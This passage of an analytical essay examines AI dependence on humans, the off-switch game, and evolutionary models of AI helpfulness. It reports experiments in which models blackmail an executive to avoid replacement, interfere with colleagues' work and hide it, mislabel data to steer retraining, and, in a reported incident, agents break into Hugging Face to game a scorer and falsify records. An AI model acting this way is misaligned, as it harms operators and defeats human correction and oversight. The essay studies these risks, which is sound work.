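This equals 2 when *p* is about 0.55. The other 45 percent then limits the overall speedup, so making AI infinitely fast at its own part would raise it only to 2.2. If AI took over half of that remainder at the same speed, the overall speedup would rise to 3.4. People have leverage if the remainder is human judgment, but they may have very little if it is waiting for experiments to finish.

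Readers of the report disagree about what comes next. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation has AI improving itself without people within a year. Hanson lists less dramatic possibilities, such as a one-time jump or developers training for the benchmarks, and doubts that gains in mathematics and coding will spread to most other work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report fast progress in publicly available models too, which they warn is getting harder to measure.

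### Chips, power and repairs

An AI that did all its own research would still run on chips that people help to make. Miners and refiners supply very pure silicon, and factories turn it into chips over months of printing, etching and coating. In the most advanced factories, machines already carry the wafers from one step to the next, but people install the machines, adjust them and find out why they have stopped. One of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines has about 100,000 parts and travels in about 40 freight containers. Specialists take months to assemble it.

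Such skills are scarce even among people. In 2023, TSMC postponed the start of production at its first Arizona factory from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough workers able to install the equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help. The company owned the designs and had built many such factories, so written instructions were evidently not enough. An AI that had read every manual would face the same difficulty and would also need a way to do the physical work.

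The electricity supply depends on people in similar ways. Workers still wind the coils of large transformers partly by hand, buyers can wait years for one, and repair crews go out after storms. Once a data centre is running, though, it needs few people from day to day. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that a training run on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Hardware faults caused most of the interruptions, but software handled nearly all of them, and only three needed significant work from staff.

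Software can work around a broken chip but can't replace it. Faulty chips caused 148 of Meta's interruptions. If each of those chips had been beyond repair, the company would have lost about 6 percent of its chips a year, and after ten years without replacements about half would still work. An AI cut off from human help might therefore decline slowly, provided the power stayed on. Its independence could be close to 1 over a week but close to 0 over 30 years. Grid operators could use their leverage within hours, while chipmakers would have to wait years.

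To sustain AI without people, robots would have to do all this work and also build and repair other robots. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to assemble other robots since 2001, in a factory that can run for up to 30 days without supervision. But people bring in parts from hundreds of suppliers and fix what the robots can't. If robots last five years, a million of them would have to build 200,000 replacements a year, along with the chips, motors and factories those replacements require.

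Small gaps in reliability add up over many steps. If making an item takes 100 steps and robots complete each one unaided 99 percent of the time, only about 37 percent of items will be finished without human help. If robots complete each step 99.99 percent of the time, about 99 percent will. Patel doubts that people will have any place in physical production once robotics is solved. He may be right about that endpoint, but an economy that is 99 percent automated can still stop if nobody does the remaining 1 percent of the work.

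### Signs that dependence is ending

The most direct test is to remove people and see whether output suffers. A software company could let AI review every change to some of its products for a year, keep human reviewers on the rest, and compare the number of serious faults. Matching numbers would mean the human reviewers had become unnecessary, while more faults in the products without them would mean the company still needed them. For research, an equivalent test would be a larger version of the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, with graders who don't know which papers came from AI and a full count of the failures.

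Tests of single agents would not detect the change that Imas and colleagues consider most important. A better sign of that change would be a thousand agents producing as much per agent as ten do on work they have to divide among themselves.

In the physical economy, a chip factory, together with its suppliers and power stations, recovering from an unforeseen breakdown without human help would be stronger evidence that AI no longer depends on people than a fall in human hours per chip. Falling hours would not be enough because total human work could still grow. If each chip took half as much human work and factories made three times as many, they would need 50 percent more human work in total. Until a factory recovers this way, the pay of the technicians who handle such breakdowns is a useful indicator. If it rises while AI spreads, companies probably still need them. If it falls, machines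 may have learned the job, or more people may have trained for it, and only the number of technicians still working would help to tell which.

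## Whether AI can be made to defer to people or care about them

If AI could manage without people, how it treated them would depend mostly on its aims. Conflict would not be inherent if developers could build AI whose aims did not oppose people's, and two prominent computer scientists have suggested how. Geoffrey Hinton wants AI to care about people, while Stuart Russell wants it to accept correction because it is unsure what people want. An AI could easily do both while people were better judges than it was, but once it became the better judge, caring about people might mean overruling them.

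### A mother controlled by her baby

Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks and now warns that AI could replace people. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports Hinton's proposal to give AI a "maternal instinct". AI would protect people as a mother protects her baby, and people would not try to dominate it. Entrepreneur quotes him as saying that "the only model" of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby". Hinton said he did not know how to build such an AI but thought researchers had to work on it.

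A baby controls its mother only in a narrow sense. It can get her out of bed by crying, but it does not decide where the family lives, and if it picks up scissors, she takes them away. People under the care of such an AI might be safe and well provided for without having the final say over anything. Unlike a child, who grows up and takes over its own decisions, they would stay in that position. Hinton's proposal would therefore do more to settle conflicts over interests than those over power.

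Mothers evolved to care for their babies because those who neglected them left fewer descendants. Developers would have to instil a similar concern for people in an AI deliberately. They would then have to find out whether the AI had that concern or only behaved as though it did, which might not become clear until nobody could switch it off.

### The off-switch game

Russell's proposal relies on a machine's uncertainty about what people want. Mohseni quotes him as saying that a machine whose objective is to satisfy human preferences, but which is unsure what those are, "will defer to human control actions". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, works out when this is true in a simple game.

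In the game, a robot considering an action has three options. It can disable its off switch and act without asking. It can propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the person, but it does not know whether this action would achieve that.

Suppose the robot is clearing out a house and considers throwing away a box of old papers. There is a 0.6 probability that the owner will be glad of the space, which makes the action worth +10 to her, and a 0.4 probability that she will miss the papers, which makes it worth −10. Throwing the box away without asking is worth, on average,

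*0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2*.

If the robot switches itself off, the result is worth 0. If it asks an owner who never makes a mistake, she will allow the action when it is worth +10 and stop it when it is worth −10. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 10, or 6. The robot has no reason to disable its off switch, because she will press it only when the action would have been bad for her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a person who never errs is never worse than the alternatives. Even if the robot were 99 percent sure that she wanted the box gone, asking would be worth 9.9 and acting alone 9.8. The advantage disappears only if the robot is certain of what she wants or learns nothing from her decision. A robot has no similar reason to leave itself exposed to lightning, because lightning could stop a good action as easily as a bad one.

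### When the machine is the better judge

People do make mistakes. Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer at rate *e*, whether or not she would really miss the papers. Asking is then worth

*0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e*.

This is more than 2 only when *e* is below 0.4. If she is wrong more often than that, the robot serves her better by throwing the box away without asking.

The limit of 0.4 is also the probability that the robot would be wrong if it acted alone. In general, when the stakes are equal either way, the robot should ask the owner only if it thinks she is less likely to be wrong than it is. If it thinks an action is good with a probability *p* of at least 0.5, this means *e* must be below *1 − p*. As it learned her tastes and became 95 percent sure of its choices, it would keep asking only if she erred less than 5 percent of the time, so it could stop asking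 her even if she had become no worse at deciding.

People tend to be more careful when more is at stake, which helps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by making the chance of a mistake

*1 / (1 + exp(v/β))*,

where *v* is how much the decision matters and *β* is how error-prone the person is. With *β* at 5, the owner errs about 12 percent of the time when *v* is 10, and 45 percent when *v* is 1. The robot should ask about the papers, because asking is worth 4.8 and acting alone only 2. If the box held old magazines that mattered a tenth as much, asking would be worth 0.15 and acting alone 0.2, so it should just get on with the job. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

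Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a small child on the way to preschool. The car should not let the child switch it off, because a toddler is a much worse judge than the car and could hardly tell what was wrong with its driving. A good mother would not let the child switch it off either. If AI surpassed adults at judging what was good for them by as much as adults surpass toddlers, Hinton's caring AI and Russell's uncertain one would have the same reason to ignore an adult who tried to switch them off.

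This leaves out the value that people place on deciding for themselves. Suppose being asked is worth 3 to the owner, whatever she then decides. Asking is now worth 9 − 10*e*, and the robot should ask unless she is wrong more than 70 percent of the time. Adults often let each other make mistakes for this reason, and an AI that cared about them could do the same. But if the papers were worth 1,000 either way and being asked were still worth only 3, the limit on her error rate would fall back to just over 40 percent. Respect for people's choices would protect their say over an AI's most important actions only if they valued that say in proportion to the stakes.

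The robot could also be wrong about how good its judgment is. Suppose it is 99 percent sure of its choices but right only 80 percent of the time, and the owner errs 5 percent of the time. It expects 9.8 from acting alone and 9.4 from asking, so it stops asking. But acting alone is actually worth 6, and asking is worth 7.5. Ryan Carey made a version of this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), showing that a robot with mistaken beliefs about what people value may stop obeying them. This kind of deference can therefore fail when an off switch is most useful, which is when the machine has made a mistake it cannot detect.

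Developers could instead try to make an AI obey people whether or not its judgment was better than theirs. Nate Soares and colleagues tried in 2015 to add this kind of obedience to an AI's existing goal. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best that Soares's group could achieve was a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Such a robot might not resist being switched off, but it would have no reason to keep the switch working.

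The game also assumes that the robot wants what is best for the owner. If it only wanted the box gone, acting alone would be worth 10 to it and asking her first would be worth 6, because she would refuse 40 percent of the time. Doubt about her wishes makes a robot defer only if it already aims to satisfy them. Mohseni therefore groups Russell with Hinton, as someone who thinks the outcome depends on whether AI cares about people.

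### Blackmail at a fictional company

Companies do not yet know how to directly make an AI defer to people or care about them, so they have to test how their trained models behave. *Agentic Misalignment*, published by Anthropic in June 2025, put 16 models from several companies in invented situations where they could achieve a goal by harming their employer. In the best-known scenario, a model handling a company's email read messages showing that an executive planned to shut it down and replace it, and that he was having an affair.

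Most of the models often threatened to expose him. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail* adds that some models did so less often.

The experiment is useful here mainly because Anthropic separately varied two possible motives, the threat of replacement and a conflict between the company's plans and the goal in the model's instructions. When neither was present, the models almost never did anything harmful. When the replacement would have the same goals as the current model, the models blackmailed less often, but some still did. In a separate scenario, a conflict of goals was enough for some models to leak documents to a competitor, even when the company assured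 them that it would not replace them.

These results fit the argument that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to resist interference. But the conflict depended on the circumstances, and it nearly vanished when the company neither threatened the model nor opposed its goal. Researchers can leave out both the threat and the opposition in an experiment, but real developers will want to replace models and change their goals, so in practice it matters more whether training can make models accept that.

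### What retraining changed

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the technical account of the same work, describes how Anthropic achieved this and which methods worked best.

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations much like those in the test. This lowered the average rate across three kinds of misconduct, including blackmail, only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained why declining was right, the rate fell to about 3 percent. They then tried training on conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. These conversations looked nothing like the test, but produced the same improvement as a set of test-like examples 28 times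 the size.

In another experiment, researchers trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on made-up stories about AI systems that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The models seemed to learn something more general than a list of forbidden acts, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to build AI that cares about people.

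A perfect score on one test can be misleading. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on situations resembling the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5, which had not had that training. Training Sonnet 4.5 to pass the test had left much of the problem in place, and the test could no longer detect it.

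### Care that gets in the way of deference

Researchers have found other kinds of misbehavior in newer models. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models to work as agents in a fictional AI company whose staff planned to alter another model so it could no longer report on its own states. The agent had objected that the change would stop the other model from withdrawing its consent, and the project leader had told it that the decision was final.

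Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the work in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. The other ten models never hid any interference in 200 runs, but all of them sometimes blocked or changed the work without permission and then told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20 runs and Opus 4.7 in two. Lynch and colleagues warn against using these numbers to rank the models, because they had searched for a scenario that would produce this kind of behaviour and had developed it on only some of the models.

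In another experiment, models had to label whether a different AI had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript, the other AI had refused on ethical grounds, such as an objection to mass surveillance, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that developers would use transcripts with this label to discourage similar behaviour in future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 74 percent. When the prompt said that developers would instead discourage behaviour with the opposite label, the rates fell to 17 and 3 percent. The transcripts were the same, so the models were evidently choosing labels for their effect on future models.

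Clearer instructions reduced the problem considerably. With a stricter definition of compliance, Mythos Preview gave the wrong label only 7 percent of the time, mostly because it declined to give one. But even with an explicit option to decline, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 17 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 27 percent of the time. Models from other companies did this much less often in the first version of the experiment, at rates of 1 to 14 percent for those that Lynch and colleagues list. However, all the refusals came from a Claude model, and other companies' models might do more to protect other values.

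The model gave its operator false information to try to stop its successors from learning to assist mass surveillance. Many people would sympathise with that aim, but an operator who cannot trust the labels cannot correct the model when its values are wrong. The model put its own judgment above the operator's, much as the robot does once *e* exceeds *1 − p*.

Too much deference can also do harm. In a third scenario, the founder of a failing company asked for help hiding a payment to himself from his investors. DeepSeek V4 altered company records to protect him in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 did so in 13, and Sonnet 4.6 never did. But in another run, GPT-5.5 used the founder's laptop to warn his investors after he had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues think it should have stopped helping and taken no further action. An AI that reliably responded this way would be safer for everyone than one that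 always obeyed or always acted on its own moral judgment, though it would sometimes have to let someone be harmed.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents taking part in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a real company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed outside account of the agents' motives. OpenAI had given them hacking exercises and told them to use only one specified weakness in each. The exercises' designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible exercises looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

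Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers. They held back from submitting them because they believed the scorer would also check how they had found the answers. METR's understanding is that OpenAI was not using any such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed.

Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, METR found that over 90 percent quickly joined in. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's attempts to cheat and because they were generally inclined to help one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the copy posted on the forum LessWrong, describes one agent that called the activity malicious and decided not to take part.

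Self-preservation explains little of this. Some agents agreed to experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own exercises, so that others could learn from the result. Other agents pressured those that hesitated, telling one that it had nothing to lose and could save hundreds. Many of the volunteers already thought they were bound to fail, so they had less to give up, but the sacrifice was still for the benefit of the group.

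About 7 percent of the agents whose transcripts METR examined had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, always in small experiments. Whenever METR saw agents explain their interest in doing this, they were aiming to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. That is slightly reassuring, but the records would still have misled anyone who relied on them.

Roughly 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, although OpenAI had turned off some of its safeguards for the test. METR notes that agents from other companies have improvised message boards too, and points to a UK AI Security Institute incident report on unsanctioned behaviour during cybersecurity tests.

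### Three explanations

The most worrying explanation is that AI systems already have interests that compete with those of their operators. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score and OpenAI wanted an honest test, so their aims did conflict. In the blackmail experiment, harmful behaviour appeared when the company's plans threatened the model or its goal, and almost disappeared otherwise. But a model can act on a goal in its instructions without having a lasting goal of its own, and nobody has shown that these models have one.

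Another explanation is that training rewarded the wrong thing. Acemoglu took this view in September 2026 and called the result "distorted intelligence". If a model scores well in training whenever a program accepts its answer, it may learn to get its answers accepted by any available means. This explanation fits the break-in well. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If the agents that used them also scored higher, training would have reinforced the habit. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to investigate whether particular training runs caused it, and that this could take weeks or months.

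Kutasov and colleagues blame the blackmail mainly on gaps in safety training, not on faulty rewards. If rewards had been teaching Claude to misbehave, more training with rewards should have made its behaviour worse, but it kept improving. Almost all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, so it had not taught Claude how to behave when it could take actions for itself. They think Claude fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. In one of their tests, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. These findings are good evidence about Anthropic's models at that time, but they do not show what caused the behaviour of OpenAI's agents a year later.

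The last explanation is that the tests are artificial. Few employees read about an executive's affair just before he dismisses them, and a model might treat such a coincidence as fiction. But if models misbehaved only because they recognised a test, they should have behaved better when they believed the situation was real. Anthropic found the opposite in 2025. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in only 6.5 percent of those in which it said it was being tested. In the newer sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its interference in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test and in 4 of the other 8, too small a difference to mean much. Artificial conditions probably affect how often models misbehave, but they could make the problem look smaller as well as larger, and they cannot explain damage to a real company.

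These explanations overlap, because a badly chosen reward can give a machine an aim that opposes its operator's. But they imply different remedies, which matters for whether the conflict is inherent. If the cause is a bad reward or a gap in training, developers can fix it, and Anthropic's results show that they have done so in at least one serious case. If nearly any goal gives a capable AI a reason to resist correction, developers will have to keep finding and fixing new cases as models improve. The off-switch game suggests that this could become harder, since an AI with better judgment has less reason to defer to people even if its aims are good.

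Developers also have to know whether a fix has worked. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, rates the risk from misalignment as low, but the company is rating its own product. Outside investigators also face limits. METR had six days at OpenAI, which could remove any non-public information from the report, and a commenter on LessWrong called for the kind of access that air-crash investigators get. Because there was too much material for people to read, METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of it. METR did not catch the model lying, but could not rule out that it had.

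## Whether competition among AI systems favours those that help people

Developers replace their models every few months, and anyone can copy or alter a published model. Training one AI to care about people would achieve little if less caring versions later displaced it. Biologists have long studied a similar problem. An organism uses resources when it helps another species, so relatives that accept that species' help without returning it should leave more offspring and eventually take over. Yet partnerships between species exist, and some have lasted more than a billion years.

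### How living partners enforce cooperation

Soybean plants feed sugar to bacteria in nodules on their roots, and the bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plants can use. In 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues surrounded some nodules with a gas mixture that contained almost no nitrogen, so the bacteria inside had almost none to convert. The plants cut the oxygen supply to those nodules, and the bacteria there reproduced only about half as much. Biologists call this a sanction. Other species choose better partners instead, as reef fish do when they swim away from a cleaner fish that bites them.

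Mohseni points out that both methods work only if the plant controls something the bacteria need. The plant must also still need the nitrogen the bacteria provide. After researchers in Michigan had fertilised plots with nitrogen for 22 years, the bacteria living with clover there had become less helpful to the plant than those on unfertilised plots.

Some very unequal partnerships last because the stronger partner needs the weaker one. Mitochondria, which release energy from food inside cells, descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell. Most of their genes have moved to the host cell's nucleus, and human mitochondria now have only 37. They can no longer live independently, but nearly all complex cells still have mitochondria because the cells need them.

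*Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in animals' guts, was the first complex cell found to have no mitochondria at all. The gut has little oxygen, so the organism's ancestors had little use for mitochondria as a source of energy, but they still needed them to build iron-sulphur clusters for their proteins. They then acquired bacterial genes that let them build the clusters elsewhere in the cell, and the mitochondria disappeared. An AI that needed people for only one task could likewise suddenly stop needing them.

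Domestication also lasts, but one partner sets the terms. There are about 1.5 billion cattle, while their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in 1627. Cattle have done very well by the biologist's measure of success, number of offspring. But the farmer decides when a cow breeds, what happens to her calf and when she dies. Mohseni warns that people could end up in the cow's position in relation to AI.

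### Helping people as a kind of insurance

Lo and Zhao show how selection could favour AI systems that help people, even though helping leaves those systems less to put into copying themselves. In their November 2026 draft, each line of AI systems consists of one model's copies and successors. In every cycle of training and deployment, a copy either puts everything it earns into making more copies or uses part of it to provide a service to people. Lo and Zhao call the second behaviour alignment, but they model only what the systems do, not what goals they have.

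Helpful AI systems gain a competitive advantage only if people reward them in particular, rather than feeling a general gratitude. Suppose one line of AI improved public health, and healthier people built more data centres. Rival lines could use those data centres too, so they would share the benefit even though the helpful line had put in all the effort.

In the model, all the copies of an AI system may fail together because they have the same flaw or rely on the same power supply, and people then choose which ones to restore. Suppose such a failure happens in 2 percent of cycles, helping reduces a copy's growth by 10 percent, and people restore only helpful copies. A line that never helps grows fastest until the first failure destroys it, while a line that always helps survives but grows 10 percent less in every normal cycle.

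The line that grows fastest in the long run has a fifth of its copies helping at any time. Over 50 cycles with one failure, it keeps only a fifth as many copies through the failure as the line that always helps, but it outgrows that line by a factor of about 65 in the other 49 cycles and ends up 13 times as large. Helping people protects a line against failures but slows its growth the rest of the time, so selection favours only as much helping as the risk of failure justifies.

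Let *p* be the chance of a failure, *c* the cost of helping, and *s* the chance that people restore a helpful copy, with a chance of *1 − s* for an unhelpful one. Let *h* be the line's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of what people can do for it. The share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

*p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h) / (2s − 1)*,

or zero if this is negative. In the example, *p/c* is 0.2, and the rest is zero because people never make mistakes and the line can't restore itself. If *s* falls to 0.95, the share drops to about 0.15, and at 0.85 it is zero. Even with perfect accuracy, it reaches zero once the line can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can.

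The result also depends on copies of a model acting independently, so that some help while others don't. If all the copies made the same choice in each cycle, selection would favour either constant help or none. In the example, selection would switch to favouring no help once the line could restore itself 0.6 percent as well as people could. Copies of a real model share the same training, so they may be closer to all making the same choice than to acting independently.

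People reward AI systems they like, but those may not be the systems that do them the most good. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, users protested, and the company restored the older model for subscribers within days. Earlier that year, OpenAI had reversed an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering.

### How the incentive to help can disappear

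An AI line could spend resources on its own backups instead of helping people. If a dollar spent on backups protected it better than a dollar spent on helping, selection in Lo and Zhao's model would favour dropping the help completely. The change would be abrupt and could come with little warning, even after years of helpful behaviour.

The incentive can also weaken without new technology. Suppose people have a fixed capacity to restore AI systems, and a line can at first restore itself 3 percent as well as people can. If the number of copies grows tenfold, each copy gets a tenth as much human help, and the figure rises to 30 percent, past the limit of about 20 percent in the earlier example. A repair that works for every copy at once, such as a software patch, would avoid this problem.

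People may also stop checking which systems deserve help. Checking costs money, but the better behaviour it encourages can benefit everyone, including those who didn't pay. Lo and Zhao treat checking as a trait that people inherit, which is hard to take literally because AI changes much faster than human populations do. But companies are also tempted to let others pay. Checking can survive if those who check keep some of the benefit and enough people are already checking.

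Regular rewards would favour helpful AIs more reliably than rescue after a failure. If people are 90 percent accurate in judging which copies help, and helping slows a copy's growth by 10 percent, a bonus worth 12.5 percent of normal growth makes constant help the best strategy, however rare failures are. But most customers reward an AI for what it does for them, so a company that buys software to cut its wage bill has no reason to pay extra for benefits to everyone else.

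### A race between human and AI growth

Even if selection favours some help, it may be too little for people. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, AI systems have to help at least 32 percent of the time for the human population to keep growing as AI becomes abundant, and they start below that level. A growing human population can restore AI systems more effectively, which gives them more reason to help, but a growing AI population also does more harm through the systems that don't help. Human population growth lasts if the share of helpful behaviour passes 32 percent before this harm reverses it.

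From one starting point, human growth won within ten human generations in 52 percent of 1,000 runs, which differed only in the number and timing of failures. Lo and Zhao illustrate a winning run with five failures in the first human generation and a losing run with one. The extra failures slowed AI's growth and gave people more time.

The outcome is different if AI cannot restore itself at all. As the human population shrinks, AI becomes less able to recover from failures, so the AI population shrinks too and the human population can grow again. Under the model's assumptions, an AI that depends completely on people cannot drive them to extinction, although many people could be lost before the population recovers.

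Lo and Zhao chose the starting point and the other values behind the 52 percent figure, so it is not a forecast. They also tested 400,000 combinations of values and found that selection favoured enough help for people in only 2.4 percent of them. With a regular reward worth 20 percent of normal growth, that share rose to 36.4 percent. With more favourable ranges for four of the values, it was 99.7 percent. The direction of these changes is informative, but the percentages mostly reflect the ranges Lo and Zhao chose. Lo and Zhao have no data on how often such failures would happen.

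### Why harsher penalties can favour fakers

People could also punish unhelpful systems by limiting how many copies anyone may run. Lo and Zhao compare four types of AI under such a penalty: one that is openly unhelpful, one that helps, one that fakes helpfulness well enough to pass every test, and one that escapes human control. Helping slows a system's growth by 10 percent, faking by 15 percent, and escaping by 20 percent. The tests misclassify 10 percent of the helpful and openly unhelpful systems. The table shows how fast each type grows compared with an unhelpful system that faces no penalty.

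| Growth lost as a penalty | Openly unhelpful | Helpful | Faking | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Helpful systems grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 0.12 and 0.56. If it is weaker, openly unhelpful systems grow faster. A stronger penalty favours systems that fake helpfulness, because it falls on helpful systems that the tests misjudge, while fakers lose the same 15 percent however large it is.

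Better tests would remove the upper limit on the penalty. If they misjudged only 5 percent of systems, helpful ones would stay ahead even if the penalty were a complete ban. But if faking helpfulness took fewer resources than helping, no penalty would keep helpful systems ahead. Whether they stay ahead therefore depends mostly on how often the tests are wrong and how easily an AI can fool them.

Lo and Zhao cite evidence that training can have this effect. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but learned to hide it.

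Good behaviour can also outlast the controls that produced it, so early results can greatly overstate how helpful AI systems will be in the long run. Lo and Zhao simulated 40 cycles of penalties and rewards and then removed both. In all three cases, AI systems helped at least 87 percent of the time, on average, over the next human generation (25 years). The rate eventually fell to between 20 and 48 percent, typically after 12 to 45 human generations.

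### When less generous AI systems spread

Mohseni works out when helpful AI systems can keep unhelpful variants from spreading. Suppose variants multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, and helpful ones keep 80% of their resources and leave 20% to people. An unhelpful variant leaves people nothing, but monitors have an 80% chance of detecting it and then take half of its resources. It loses 40% on average (0.8 × 50%) and keeps 60%, so helpful systems multiply faster and stop it from spreading.

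In general, unhelpful variants spread when

*σq < x*,

where *σ* is the fraction that monitors take, *q* is the probability of detection and *x* is the share that helpful systems leave to people. In the example, they would spread if detection fell below 0.4. They would also spread if helpful systems left people half of their resources, because an expected sanction of 0.4 would then be too small. The more generous AI systems are, the more enforcement their generosity needs.

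The source of the monitors matters too. Suppose they come from the same AI population, and unhelpful monitors never report anything. If half the population is unhelpful, the probability of detection falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the expected sanction falls to 0.2, the same amount that helpful systems give up. Unhelpful variants therefore die out if they start below half the population and take over if they start above it. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. Software companies that let AI review AI-written code should take this advice seriously, especially if the same model writes and reviews the code.

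A sanction in this model can be anything that reduces an unhelpful variant's resources, including customers leaving it or a developer retiring it. The model has no fakers that always pass, so a heavier sanction never backfires as it can in Lo and Zhao's model. The result depends most on the assumption that systems spread faster when they keep more resources. Today's AI systems don't keep what they earn, and their developers decide how many copies to run. The assumption would be more realistic if AI systems owned property and paid for their own computing, as Salib and Goldstein propose to allow.

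Even if all AI systems cared about people, they could leave people with too few resources. When one system gives people resources, the others that care about people get what they want without giving up any of their own, so each has a reason to let the others give. Mohseni concludes that one well-aligned AI would not be enough, and that every AI with substantial resources would have to meet the required level of alignment.

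### A model that assumes good government

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) presents a more hopeful model, in which people and AI benefit each other under rules that limit conflict. Its simulations track the average levels of human well-being, AI development, governance strength and conflict. With moderate governance, the simulated society scores 0.991 on an index of coexistence. Without governance, it scores 0.320 and AI comes to dominate. With excessive governance, AI does not dominate, but the score is still only 0.352.

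Chakraborty also tried 1,225 combinations of initial AI development and governance, running each once. Of these, 52.5 percent led to coexistence, 40.5 percent to domination by AI, and 7 percent to a stable state with little benefit for anyone. The more developed AI was at the start, the more likely it was to dominate. The coexistence figure is close to Lo and Zhao's 52 percent only by coincidence, since they ran a single starting point many times.

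The simulation results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The underlying theory gives society a score that rises with safety, mutual benefit, reversibility and AI development and falls with conflict, and the equations always move society towards a higher score. The equations also assume that governance reduces conflict. Excessive governance scores badly partly because the score counts AI development as a success in itself. The model includes no rival AI systems competing for resources, so it cannot show whether a selfish one would spread. Chakraborty describes the simulations as illustrative, and nobody has fitted this model, Mohseni's, or Lo and Zhao's to data.

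### Whether developers are breeders

Researchers also disagree about whether AI systems evolve like wild animals. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argued that AI meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: models differ, their differences affect how widely they spread, and new models inherit features that developers copy from successful ones. Hendrycks expected this to produce selfish AI. In nature, helping evolves mainly between relatives or between partners who can repay each other, and he thought neither condition was likely to hold between people and a much more capable AI.

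*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts any trait that expands AI's influence at people's expense as selfish, so an AI can be selfish in this sense without bad intentions. Its example is an AI that helps people build more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to understand.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum, and that domesticated animals meet them too. Evolution in the wild mostly works through small, unplanned changes that parents pass to their offspring. AI developers make large, deliberate changes, borrow ideas from rivals, and keep the models that suit their purposes. This is more like breeding, and breeders can select for obedience. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems reproducing without human supervision, or "going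 feral", could be a grave danger.

Boudry takes that danger seriously in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). He calls natural selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, and considers instrumental convergence the more contested argument. Selection has already had similar effects on a small scale in Tierra, an artificial world that researchers keep isolated, where programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites and deception have evolved there without anyone designing them.

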